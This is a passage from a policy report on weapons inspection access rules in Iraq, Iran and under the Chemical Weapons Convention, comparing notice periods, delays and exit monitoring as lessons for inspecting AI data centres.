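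### How Iraq accounted for the magnets

The UN Security Council responded the same day with its *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1991), which condemned Iraq for the shots and for ignoring the request not to move anything, and warned of "serious consequences" if it happened again. President George H. W. Bush said that existing resolutions already allowed military action. Blix and Ekeus flew to Baghdad with a third UN official, and their report is in the United Nations' *Lettre datée du 4 juillet 1991* (1991).

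On 1 and 2 July, Iraq first showed inspectors other equipment at Fallujah in place of what they had seen on the trucks, and then some destroyed items that had no use in making weapons material. The head of its atomic energy commission said that Iraq had never had an enrichment programme. But Iraq promised immediate access and accepted that inspectors could stop and search moving vehicles. Blix and Ekeus told the Iraqis that inspectors could look for movable objects at short notice or none, so the 24-hour rule hardly applied any longer to searches for such objects, where it had done the most harm.

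On 7 July, nine days after the shots, Iraq handed over a list of enrichment equipment and its locations. Crews had buried most of the equipment at scattered sites in the desert. Thorne writes that they had tried to blow up some of the magnets, but the metal was too thick. The declaration also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that the IAEA had not known about. Inspectors checked the equipment in the desert, had it brought to Tuwaitha, and began supervising its destruction in October.

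Kay later told the US Senate that Iraqi crews had filed serial numbers off some equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Sleuth Credits Allied Data on Iraq*. Inspectors therefore could not simply have matched that equipment to a list. The photographs from Fallujah gave them an independent record and made the denials hard to keep up, but it is difficult to say how much the photographs would have achieved without the threat of air strikes.

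Inspectors found it as hard to take records away as to get into sites. In September 1991 another team, acting on a tip, found documents from the weapons programme that a security lapse had left in two buildings in central Baghdad. For four days, Iraqi officials would not let the inspectors leave the car park with the papers. The papers the team kept included a progress report on the design of a bomb.

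### Sensitive sites and palaces

Later disputes were mostly about places that Iraq called too sensitive to search. A chronology by the Washington Institute, a think tank, records that in March 1996 Iraq delayed inspectors for a day at a site thought to hold military documents, and that the inspectors then found the important documents gone. In June Iraq kept a team out of five Republican Guard facilities on grounds of national security, according to Reuters' *Iraq agrees to grant United Nations arms experts immediate access*. The UN Security Council called the refusals a "clear violation" in *Resolution 1060* (1996).

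On 22 June 1996 Ekeus and Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, agreed on a special procedure for sites that Iraq declared sensitive. The team would wait outside for a senior Iraqi official, and a small group, normally four inspectors, would then go in first. Iraq still got no advance notice, but the delay before entry was supposed to shrink from a day or more to the time the official needed to drive there. Iraq also no longer had to let a large foreign team move freely through a barracks.

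Four people search slowly, however. Working in two pairs and spending five minutes on each room, they would need more than eight hours to search a site with 200 rooms, and staff could use that time to hide or destroy evidence in the last room. The procedure also worked only if Iraq followed it. Less than a month later, Iraq blocked a team at a site outside Baghdad, in what The Independent called the first test of the agreement. In September 1997, inspectors waiting outside another sensitive site filmed guards moving files, burning papers and tipping ash into a river, but they could not tell what the papers had said.

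Iraq then declared its presidential compounds off limits. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, settled that dispute in Baghdad on 23 February 1998 with a memorandum covering eight compounds. Senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors to guarantee good behaviour. Assembling the diplomats took time, and the eight sites were known in advance. The first visit began on 26 March, 31 days after the agreement. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy head, reported that the buildings were largely empty and that the compounds outside Baghdad contained no documents or computers. Iraq said it had cleared them because it expected air strikes. That explanation was plausible in early 1998, which shows how little a search can establish after a month's warning.

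In late 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating, the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. No UN weapons inspectors returned under the Council's mandate for almost four years. A new inspection body, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), had stronger powers when it arrived in November 2002. Resolution 1441 removed the special treatment of presidential sites. It also let inspectors freeze a site by declaring a zone around it where Iraq had to stop all ground and air movement. Under such a freeze, Iraq would have been in breach as soon as the trucks at Fallujah moved. Blix, by then the head of UNMOVIC, told the Council in January 2003 that Iraq had opened every site his inspectors asked for, promptly in all but one case.

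### Obstruction without weapons

Prompt access at that stage could not make up for the missing records. UNSCOM had spent years asking what became of weapons that Iraq said it had destroyed in 1991, and Iraq often could not prove it had destroyed them. UNMOVIC grouped the unresolved questions into 29 clusters. It left most of them open because it lacked convincing evidence, and only a few because the evidence contradicted Iraq's account. Many governments took these gaps, together with a decade of blocked access, as a sign that Iraq was hiding stockpiles.

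Kay, who led the Iraq Survey Group's search of the country after the 2003 invasion, told the Senate in January 2004 that "we were all wrong" about Iraq's weapons, as Time's *U.S. weapons inspector David Kay testifies before the Senate* records. The group's final report, issued later that year under Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and apparently its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. Iraq had done this in secret, although the resolution called for UN supervision, so it had no witnesses to call on later.

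Iraq had other reasons to obstruct. It was hiding documents and what remained of its weapons programmes, at least until the mid-1990s. It was protecting Saddam Hussein, whose guards worked at some of the places inspectors wanted to see, and it did not want Iran to know how weak Iraq was. It also accused the inspectors of spying. Kay admitted in 1992 that some team members had been on loan from intelligence agencies. In 1999 the press reported that American agencies had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, which made the accusation hard to dismiss.

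A refusal is stronger evidence of guilt when an innocent party would be unlikely to refuse. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose inspectors think there is a 50% chance that a site is hiding something, and that a guilty operator would refuse entry 90% of the time. A refusal then raises the probability of guilt to only 60% if an innocent operator would refuse 60% of the time, but to 90% if an innocent operator would refuse 10% of the time. A procedure that protects legitimate secrets therefore makes a refusal more informative, because it gives an honest operator fewer reasons to refuse. This is the best argument for the 1996 procedure, despite its poor results. A data-centre operator with customers' files and unreleased models to protect would also have honest reasons to refuse auditors entry.

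At Fallujah the inspectors knew what the refusal meant because they saw what was leaving the site. The 1993 chemical weapons treaty made watching the exits a formal part of some inspections. Iraq also faced consequences for its refusal in 1991, when the Council was united and willing to threaten force. The Washington Institute argues that the Council became more timid after 1993, as its members divided. By 1998 Iraq was already under heavy sanctions, and the main remaining penalty was bombing, which ended the inspections it was supposed to enforce. A smaller, automatic penalty for refusing access would be easier to use and would not require proof of what was inside the site.

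## Nuclear inspections: two-hour and 24-hour access, and the delays in Iran

Unlike Iraq after 1991, most countries have agreed to nuclear inspections by treaty. The IAEA usually has to give them a day's or a week's notice, but inspectors already on a site can ask to see another building there within two hours. In Iran, inspectors have sometimes waited months for access, and crews have refitted or demolished buildings before inspectors got in. Inspectors still found uranium particles at most of these places, so sampling can partly make up for a delay when the forbidden activity involves uranium.

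### Where inspectors may go

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors check that none is missing. These agreements follow a 1972 model, INFCIRC/153, reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Inspectors may examine records, measure nuclear material themselves, and use cameras and seals. In a routine inspection, they may enter only "strategic points", which the IAEA selects when it studies the facility's design and then writes into its arrangements with the state. At a fuel factory, these might be the store where uranium arrives and the hall where finished fuel waits for shipment. Inspectors checking the design itself may go beyond the strategic points, according to an IAEA guide for states, but only at declared facilities.

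If the state's explanations do not satisfy the IAEA, the agency can ask for a special inspection at another location. It must consult the state first, and it needs the state's agreement to visit any new location. If they disagree, the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors can call on the state to act urgently, but it cannot force the state to grant access. In 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, which refused and within weeks announced that it was leaving the treaty.

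The Board approved a broader agreement, the Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), in 1997, after Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from routine inspections. A state that adopts the protocol must describe every building on its nuclear sites and report uranium mines, workshops that make centrifuge parts, and relevant research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors have a right of "complementary access" to any place on those sites and to the other places the state has reported. They may also take environmental samples anywhere in the country, though a state that is "unable" to admit them to a location can offer a neighbouring one or another way to answer the inspectors' questions.

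To protect commercial secrets, the state can ask for managed access, which can mean covering a machine or keeping inspectors to an agreed route. These arrangements must not stop inspectors from establishing that a location has no undeclared nuclear material. The protocol is voluntary, and the IAEA has only the older rights in a state that has not adopted it.

### How much notice the IAEA must give

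The notice period depends on what inspectors want to see and, in some cases, on how useful the material would be for making a bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to around 5% for most power reactors and around 90% for weapons. The main rules are in paragraphs 83 and 84 of INFCIRC/153 and Article 4 of the Additional Protocol.

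| Type of access | Minimum notice | Where inspectors may go |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection of a plant or store with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 24 hours | Strategic points |
| Other routine inspections, including power reactors | One week | Strategic points |
| Unannounced routine inspection | None | Strategic points |
| Special inspection | As promptly as possible after consultation | Additional places, if the state agrees |
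| Additional Protocol, separate visit | 24 hours | Any place on a nuclear site, other reported places, and anywhere else for sampling |
| Additional Protocol, during another inspection on the same site | Two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances | Any place on that site |

The two-hour rule works because inspectors are already there for another reason. They can announce a routine inspection a week ahead and, once there, ask to see a workshop that nobody had mentioned. An operator hiding forbidden work in the workshop could clear it out before every routine visit, but that would interrupt the work each time and involve more people.

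The IAEA may carry out only a portion of its routine inspections unannounced, and it must take the operator's work programme into account. Whenever practicable, it must also tell the state the general periods in which it expects to inspect, so the operator may know the month of an unannounced inspection but not the day.

Under the Additional Protocol, the written notice must give the reasons for the visit and the activities planned, so the operator learns in advance what inspectors are looking for. Access takes place only during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. Serving a 24-hour notice in the morning therefore avoids an extra overnight wait. If the IAEA served it at 6 p.m. on Monday, it would expire after closing time on Tuesday, and inspectors would get in at 8 a.m. on Wednesday, 38 hours after the notice.

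The state may also get early warning of a visit. When the IAEA finds an inconsistency in a declaration, it normally has to let the state explain before it requests access, and a question about a particular building suggests that inspectors may want to see it. The protocol lets the IAEA skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. A visa application can also reveal a planned trip. The protocol requires the state to issue inspectors multiple-entry visas within a month, valid for at least a year, so an inspector who already holds one can travel without applying again.

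The IAEA sends its notice by fax or email to a national authority, which then has to tell the operator. National law can add further steps. In the United States, *22 USC 8122* allows complementary access only after the government has given written notice to the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge. BIS, whose officers also check exported servers abroad, handles these notices. Under *Section 784.4* of the federal regulations, a location has four hours to consent, and if it doesn't, BIS seeks a warrant. Four hours fits within a 24-hour notice period, but getting a contested warrant might take longer. BIS can also send an advance team to help the location prepare, though it may not have one available with only a day's notice.

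The English and German versions of Switzerland's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021* (2021) differ on when the two-hour deadline for access starts in an unannounced inspection. In the English version it starts when the inspectors arrive, and in the German version when they announce the inspection. The deadline is the same if inspectors announce themselves at the gate. If they telephone from an airport an hour away, the operator has until three hours after the call under the English version, but only two under the German.

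### Mailbox declarations and random inspections

Even two hours' notice leaves an operator time to rewrite its records. Mailbox declarations are meant to prevent this by making the operator commit to its entries before it knows whether anyone will check them. At least once a day, the operator enters its receipts, production and shipments into a secure electronic mailbox. It also agrees to keep each new item on site for a set number of days. The IAEA chooses inspection dates at random, and inspectors compare the latest entries with the items in the building.

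According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA and the state agree on the contents of the mailbox case by case, and the state need not have adopted the Additional Protocol. The holding period matters as much as the mailbox, because without it an operator could claim to have just shipped a missing item. Baker proposed a holding period for chips for the same reason.

*Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* (1994) describes a six-month trial at a Westinghouse fuel factory in the United States. Staff made daily declarations about cylinders of uranium hexafluoride and finished fuel assemblies. IAEA inspectors came eight times at short notice and checked both with instruments that did not damage them. The trial showed that a large working factory could operate under this routine, but not how well the method detects cheating, because Westinghouse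 was cooperating.

Random inspections burden both the operator and the IAEA. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, calculated that burden for a large centrifuge enrichment plant. Their target was a 50% chance of detecting, within a year, the diversion of low-enriched uranium containing 75 kg of uranium-235. With six inspections a year, the operator would have to hold each cylinder for 32 days. The holding time falls to 20 days with ten inspections, 14 days with 14, and 11 days with 18, so doubling the number of inspections roughly halves it. Boyer and colleagues favour 10 to 14 inspections a year as tolerable for both sides.

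They also considered an operator who runs undeclared uranium through the plant between visits. If the undeclared cylinders are connected for *T* days, and *r* random inspections fall within the 351 days when the operator might risk it, then

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − *T*/351)ʳ

An operator who had understated the plant's capacity by 20% would need 19 days to produce the 75 kg, and 13 inspections would give a 51% chance of detecting the production. With half as much spare capacity, production would take 37 days, and seven inspections would give about the same chance. But an operator who devoted capacity equal to that of the whole declared plant to this work would need only four days, and the same chance of detection would require 61 inspections. Boyer and colleagues think that unlikely, but the formula shows that random visits are much better at catching slow violations than quick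 ones.

Centrifuge plants had a two-hour limit long before the Additional Protocol. In 1983, after more than two years of talks, the countries that owned the technology agreed with the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom, that operators would open the centrifuge halls within two hours of a request. Inspectors could make the request during an announced visit or arrive unannounced. According to *Short notice random inspections*, the wider use of random visits grew out of this arrangement, and the IAEA was investigating such visits for Canadian reactors and the American fuel factory.

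Two hours may still be enough to disconnect a cylinder and move it. Boyer and colleagues therefore propose putting cameras where cylinders connect to the plant. The IAEA could run the cameras continuously or switch them on only when it announced an inspection. The operator would still have two hours' notice, but inspectors could see afterwards what it had done in that time.

The IAEA could not visit every plant 13 times a year. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the agency's current workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, or slightly more than two per facility. Thirteen per facility would be about 17,000 a year. Mailboxes help because an operator who doesn't know the inspection dates has to keep honest records all year, even if inspectors rarely come.

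### Five sites in Iran

Mailboxes and random visits apply to declared facilities, but most of the disputes in Iran were about undeclared places. Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since the 1970s. It also applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from late 2003 to early 2006 and again from January 2016 to February 2021.

Inspectors relied on environmental sampling at these sites. In this method, inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths or collect soil and plants. Laboratories search the samples for microscopic particles and measure the types of uranium in them. The results can show whether somebody processed or enriched the uranium.

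| Site | Start of the dispute | Inspectors took samples | What had changed | What the samples contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric, Tehran | February 2003: IAEA asks for access | August 2003 | Workshop refitted after March 2003 | Low- and high-enriched uranium |
| Lavizan-Shian, Tehran | June 2004: IAEA asks for access | Late June 2004 | Buildings demolished between August 2003 and March 2004 | No nuclear material in soil or plants |
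| Turquzabad, near Tehran | September 2018: Israel names the site publicly | February 2019 | Containers removed during 2018 | Processed natural uranium, and some particles with an altered composition |
| Varamin | January 2020: IAEA asks for access | August–September 2020 | Most buildings demolished in 2004 | Processed uranium |
| Marivan | January 2020: IAEA asks for access | August–September 2020 | Clearance work from July 2019 | Processed uranium |

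Iran admitted making centrifuge parts at the Kalaye Electric workshop but said that the workshop had never handled nuclear material. It argued that the workshop was therefore not a nuclear facility and that its safeguards agreement did not cover it. Iran let inspectors see part of the workshop in March 2003 and the rest in May, but refused sampling in June. When inspectors took samples in August, they noticed extensive changes, which Iran attributed to converting a storeroom into a laboratory.

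The samples still contained enriched uranium despite the refit, and in October Iran admitted, contrary to its earlier account, that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas in 1999 and 2002. But the particles did not prove that Iran had made highly enriched uranium, because it had bought second-hand centrifuge parts through a Pakistani network and some arrived contaminated. The IAEA later found that its evidence tended to support this explanation for most of the highly enriched particles.

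Iran admitted inspectors to Lavizan-Shian within weeks, but little remained there after the site's demolition. The site had housed a physics research centre with links to the military. Iranian officials said that the city had reclaimed the land after a dispute with the defence ministry. The IAEA found no uranium in its samples but warned that the demolition would have made any traces very hard to detect. In January 2006, inspectors sampled vacuum equipment connected with the centre, by then held at a university, and found a few particles of natural and highly enriched uranium.

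On 27 September 2018, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran had a secret atomic warehouse at Turquzabad. The IAEA took more than four months to inspect the site, probably in part because it was wary of acting on one government's intelligence without checking it. Iran is not known to have refused an inspection. The IAEA later concluded that containers at the site had held nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment, and that some had been moved intact to an unknown destination. Particles found at the site showed that uranium had been there but could not help inspectors find it.

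The longest refusal began on 26 January 2020, when the IAEA used the protocol's 24-hour rule to request access to Varamin and Marivan. Iran replied that it had no duty to respond to allegations based on documents that Israel said it had taken from a Tehran warehouse. In June, the Board called on Iran to cooperate, and on 26 August, 213 days after the request, Iran agreed to both visits. Samples from both places contained uranium particles produced by human activity, even though most of the buildings at Varamin had been gone for 16 years.

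Kalaye was the only site where the known changes followed the IAEA's request. At the other four, crews had finished or at least started work before inspectors formally asked to come. In the first section's terms, the head start contributed more to the warning time than the notice period or the access delay. For example, Israel displayed the Tehran documents in April 2018, 15 months before the clearance work at Marivan, and Iran could work out which places they mentioned. A shorter notice period would have made no difference there. Going as soon as it had grounds to ask might have helped, but the IAEA also had to avoid sending inspectors after every allegation.

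### The 24-day procedure and the argument about traces

The Additional Protocol sets a minimum notice period but no deadline for ending a refusal. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers added one for suspected undeclared sites in Iran. The IAEA first had to explain its concern and ask for clarification. If the answer did not satisfy it, it could request access, and the deadlines ran from that request:

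- Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on access or another way to settle the concern.
- A joint commission of the parties then had seven days to decide what Iran should do.
- Iran had three days to comply.

The commission had eight members: Iran, China, Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. Five votes were enough, so the Western members could outvote the other three. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the remaining Western members were one vote short. The IAEA never publicly invoked the procedure. It made its 2020 requests under the protocol, and the 213-day wait was almost nine times as long as the deal would have allowed.

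The full warning time was also longer than 24 days. The deadlines did not cover the earlier exchange of questions, and if Iran still refused access on the 24th day, the other parties had to go through a separate dispute process before UN sanctions returned. That process could add about 65 days.

The deal's defenders argued that Iran could not remove the evidence in 24 days. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary and a nuclear physicist, pointed out that work with uranium leaves traces that are extremely hard to clean up. A spherical particle of uranium oxide one micrometre across weighs about five trillionths of a gram, so one gram released as particles of that size would produce roughly 200 billion of them. A clean-up that removed all but one in a million would leave 200,000. Real spills are less uniform, and inspectors have to wipe the right surfaces, but the sheer number of particles explains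 why refitting a workshop so often fails to remove the evidence. Defenders also noted that the protocol alone had no deadline.

Critics replied that Iran could do much of the work on a bomb without using uranium. David Albright, a physicist who had worked with the IAEA's inspectors in Iraq, warned that Iran could use 24 days to move small-scale activities elsewhere and clean the site so that sampling might find nothing. The activities easiest to hide this way include making centrifuge parts, testing explosives with a substitute metal, and running computer models of a detonation. Inspectors might find explosive residue or unusual building features, but Iran could remove machine tools by truck and delete computer files within seconds.

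The Iranian cases mostly support the defenders where uranium was present. Inspectors found traces at Kalaye after about six months of obstruction, and at Varamin after 16 years. Lavizan-Shian is the exception, and shows that thorough demolition can work. None of the five cases refutes the critics, because if crews had completely removed uranium-free equipment from a site, inspectors would have had nothing to report. A long delay is therefore tolerable only if the forbidden activity contaminates its surroundings, and AI servers may be more like machine tools than uranium in this respect.

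### Access in late 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025, and the sites came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that by mid-November inspectors had been denied access to the main sites for more than sixteen months. On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that Iran would not admit them until its conditions were met and the war had ended permanently.

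Iran still allows some inspections. Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran* describes inspectors returning to several undamaged facilities in late 2025, and inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026. But ABNA's *Grossi* quotes Iran's foreign ministry spokesman as saying that an Iranian law now requires officials to coordinate their decision on each request with the Supreme National Security Council. This step has no published time limit, although the notice period for an inspection may be only 24 hours.

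Iran no longer applies the Additional Protocol, but the bombed sites fall under its older agreement. INFCIRC/153 allows for "unusual circumstances" in which a state wants to limit access for longer, but the state and the IAEA must then promptly make arrangements that still let inspectors do their job. In September the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, for the first time in 20 years. The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. In a November report to the Board, described in Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, it proposed that Iran restore access gradually.

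The main unanswered question is what happened to Iran's uranium enriched to 60%. The IAEA estimated the stock at 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, and says it could be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, roughly ten times the 25 kg of highly enriched material whose diversion the IAEA aims to detect within one month, according to Boyer and colleagues.

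Environmental sampling would help little here. Uranium was known to be at these sites, so finding particles would prove nothing, and the bombing may have spread them. Inspectors need to count and weigh the containers. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council on 28 October that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025. Because the agency lacks access, that judgement presumably rests largely on satellite images, which can show construction but not the contents of an underground container.

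The IAEA knows even less about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors were due there the next day, when the attacks began. The inspectors still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. If they had gone a day earlier, they would at least have its location and initial observations to compare with whatever they eventually find.

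Iran's refusal is weak evidence that it has diverted the stock, because a country that had moved nothing might also hesitate to show an enemy what its bombs had missed. Gharibabadi suggested that the inspection request was probably a way to find out how well American weapons had worked. The IAEA has not accused Iran of diverting the uranium, but says it cannot conclude that no diversion has taken place, and calls this a matter of serious proliferation concern.

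## Chemical weapons challenge inspections: a timetable with watched exits

The nuclear rules set no deadline for a state that has refused access to grant it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, sets deadlines for challenge inspections, which a member state can request if it suspects another of a breach. Up to five days can pass between notice and entry, but for about three of those days inspectors can stand outside the site and record what leaves. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection.

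### Who can ask, and who can stop it

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance. Its inspectors routinely visit sites that states have declared. States would not declare a secret weapons plant, so the treaty's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article also lets any member request an inspection of any place under another member's jurisdiction or control. The request must describe the suspected breach and give the information behind it, but the treaty sets no standard of proof.

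The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop a request for an inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Doing so takes three-quarters of all its members, or 31 votes. The state requesting the inspection and the state to be inspected cannot take part. Masahiko Asada, an international lawyer, points out in a chapter of Thakur and Haru (2006), *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, that absent members in effect count in favour of the inspection. If eleven members are absent, the Council therefore cannot stop it. Under Iran's 2015 nuclear deal, by contrast, five of the commission's eight members had to vote for access.

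Once the council has let a request through, the inspected state has no right to refuse the inspection. If the council later decides that the accuser abused the procedure, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the cost.

### The clock

Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the deadlines. Most run from when the team arrives at the point of entry, usually an airport. The table gives the latest times for an undeclared site.

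| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Council votes to stop the inspection | 12 hours after it receives the request |
| Inspected state learns the location of the site | 12 hours before the team's planned arrival |
| Team arrives at the point of entry | Hour 0 |
| Inspected state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | Hour 12 |
| Inspected state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | Hour 24 |
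| Team reaches the perimeter and starts its own exit monitoring | Hour 36 |
| Team enters the site | Hour 108 |
| Inspection ends | 84 hours after it begins, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it |

With the minimum notice, the warning time is at most 120 hours, plus any head start. If the inspected state uses its whole allowance, nobody has to record the exits for the first 24 of those hours. The state records them itself for the next 24, and the inspectors watch them for the last 72.

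The timetable for declared sites is much shorter. The team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing, and for most declared sites the briefing before entry is limited to three hours. Including the notice period, that gives 39 hours of warning, about a third of the time allowed for an undeclared site. Much of the difference arises because the boundary of an undeclared site has to be negotiated, whereas a declaration settles it in advance.

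*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries worked through a case in which the United States accuses a fictional country of making nerve agents at a chemical plant. The OPCW wants to send 30 inspectors, but it owns no aircraft and the scheduled flights are nearly full, so four inspectors land on the second afternoon and the other 26 a day later. The host keeps the first four in the airport area until everyone has arrived and it has examined the equipment. The team reaches the perimeter at hour 33, and the host then makes it wait until exactly hour 108.

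In this scenario, inspectors enter 121 hours after the formal notice and 141 hours after the United States made its request. The extra 20 hours matter because the request goes to every member of the council, and the workshop thought it unrealistic to expect the accused state not to hear of it. The accuser can withhold the name of the site until just before the 12-hour notice, but because a guilty government already knows where its weapons plant is, this does little to surprise it.

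### Arguing about the boundary

The accusing state draws a requested perimeter around the site. The line must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. The inspected state can accept this perimeter or propose an alternative, which must enclose the whole requested area and should stay close to it.

If the two sides have not agreed on a perimeter within 24 hours of the team's arrival, the state must take the inspectors to its own alternative perimeter. If a further 72 hours of talks there bring no agreement, the alternative becomes final. The state can therefore insist on its own perimeter, but it cannot use the dispute to keep inspectors out indefinitely. The 108-hour limit on entry is the sum of 36 hours to reach the perimeter and 72 hours of talks.

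A state may want a larger perimeter for innocent reasons, such as keeping foreign inspectors with cameras away from an unrelated military building. Tucker's workshop also considered that a state might want one to give its staff more places to hide things taken from the suspect buildings, and inspectors more ground to search in the same 84 hours. Extending a one-kilometre-square site by 100 metres on every side adds 44% to its area. The inspectors can refuse the larger perimeter, but they then spend time arguing about it.

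Part X does not require equipment to stay in place, so a crew can spend the five days moving it between buildings inside the perimeter.

### What inspectors may search at the exits

The inspected state can record exits itself, using traffic logs, photographs or video. The OPCW considered this self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility", according to Tucker, and Asada calls it meaningless if the state means to hide evidence. It may still have some value, because a satellite photograph could reveal a convoy that the state left out of its log. The state can also let inspectors keep the record from the start, and an honest government has good reason to do so.

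When the team reaches the perimeter, it identifies the vehicle exits, then logs and films the traffic. It works in a band extending up to 50 metres outside the perimeter. Inspectors may also go under escort to any other part of the perimeter to check for more exits. That right could have helped the team at Fallujah in 1991, where the trucks left through a back gate the inspectors had not been told about.

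Inspectors may search vehicles that leave, though the state can limit what they see inside. If it does, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the vehicle is not carrying evidence of the suspected breach. Three kinds of traffic are exempt:

- people, whether they are entering or leaving
- vehicles entering the site
- personal passenger cars leaving it

In one trial at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left during a change of shift. The inspectors could not search them all, so they concentrated on tankers and on large trucks carrying drums. That made sense for chemicals, but anyone could have driven out with a box of documents. The exemption for incoming vehicles would matter more in a search for missing equipment, because the site could bring in replicas in full view of the inspectors.

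Watching gates also takes up inspectors' time. Participants in Tucker's workshop expected each inspector to spend eight hours of every 24 on active inspection, which gives a team of 30 about 840 working hours in an 84-hour inspection. Keeping two people at each of two gates day and night would take 336 of those hours, or 40%. In the invented case, the host sends its workers home and offers to seal every gate but one. Sealing the gates frees some inspectors, but with the workers gone, the team can interview only the plant manager and has trouble finding keys.

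### Managed access

Once inside, inspectors negotiate managed access to each building, as nuclear inspectors sometimes do. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, site staff may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off displays. Staff may also ask inspectors to choose a set number or percentage of buildings or rooms instead of seeing them all. In exceptional cases, staff may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

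In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered or closed is unrelated to the suspected breach. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. If it gives less than full access, it must also try to offer another way to resolve the suspicion. It may take account of its constitution when deciding how much access to give, but it may not use its constitution or national security to hide a violation. In the United States, officials need a separate warrant for each private owner who refuses entry.

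Random selection works better in some buildings than in others. In the workshop's case, the host lets inspectors choose five of the 15 rooms in a research laboratory by number. The five they choose are empty and dimly lit. On the way out, the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area, but the host refuses to open it because the inspectors had not chosen it.

If one of the 15 rooms held the evidence, a random choice of five would miss it two times in three. If three rooms held evidence, the chance of missing all of them would be 26%. Participants in Tucker's workshop thought the method best suited to spaces that look alike and have the same purpose, such as rows of storage bunkers. For the laboratory, several of them preferred to walk through the whole building with the doors open and then choose five rooms to examine closely. Racks in a data hall are more like the bunkers,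 and the rooms around the hall are more like the laboratory.

Managed access also applies to chemical samples. The state can insist on software that hides part of the result. At the strictest of its five settings, the chemist learns only whether the sample contains a banned chemical on the treaty's main list. This protects a company's recipes, but the chemist cannot tell how good the match is or whether the machine is working properly. The software also does not report weapons chemicals missing from the treaty's lists. The workshop suggested analysing samples fully in front of the host instead.

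British officials who ran trial inspections at their own government's sites concluded that no building is too sensitive for some form of access, provided staff prepare it carefully. That is encouraging for operators worried about trade secrets, but the preparation means inspectors wait longer to get in.

### Which evidence survives five days

The long delay is easier to defend for chemical weapons than for most other things. Asada cites arms control experts who thought detectors could find traces of a chemical agent in the vessels where a plant had made it, even after extensive cleaning. Inspectors may also take wipes and samples of air, soil and waste water in the band outside the perimeter as soon as they reach it, so they do not have to wait until hour 108 to start looking. Large production equipment is hard to get past a watched gate, and removing it before the watch begins leaves empty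 foundations and cut pipes.

Traces help only if inspectors reach the right vessel with enough time left to analyse samples. Tucker reports an OPCW estimate that a team could collect and analyse between five and seven samples on site. To have results before leaving, the team should take the samples at least 48 hours before the inspection ends, or within the first 36 hours. Unpacking and testing the laboratory takes four to six of those 36 hours.

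The timetable would work much less well for AI servers. In the first section's example, 20 crews could clear 1,250 servers in just over 31 hours. Under the challenge inspection clock, they could remove 960 before anyone had to record the exits, and the rest before inspectors reached the perimeter 48 hours after notice. With only one loading bay, 290 servers would still be in the building when the inspectors arrived, and the operator would also have had to take the risk of leaving 24 truckloads out of its own log. But removing a surplus of 125 servers would take less than seven hours even with one bay, and would not have to be logged.

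The procedure does almost nothing to secure data for inspectors. Even if nobody deletes any files, the exit rules let an employee carry them out on a storage drive in a pocket, and managed access lets the host log off the computers that remain. Tucker adds that the OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing, so inspectors could examine a hard disk only as far as their own skills allowed. Chemical inspectors can accept these gaps because they can look for other evidence, but data may be the only evidence of a finished training run.

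### Practice without a real case

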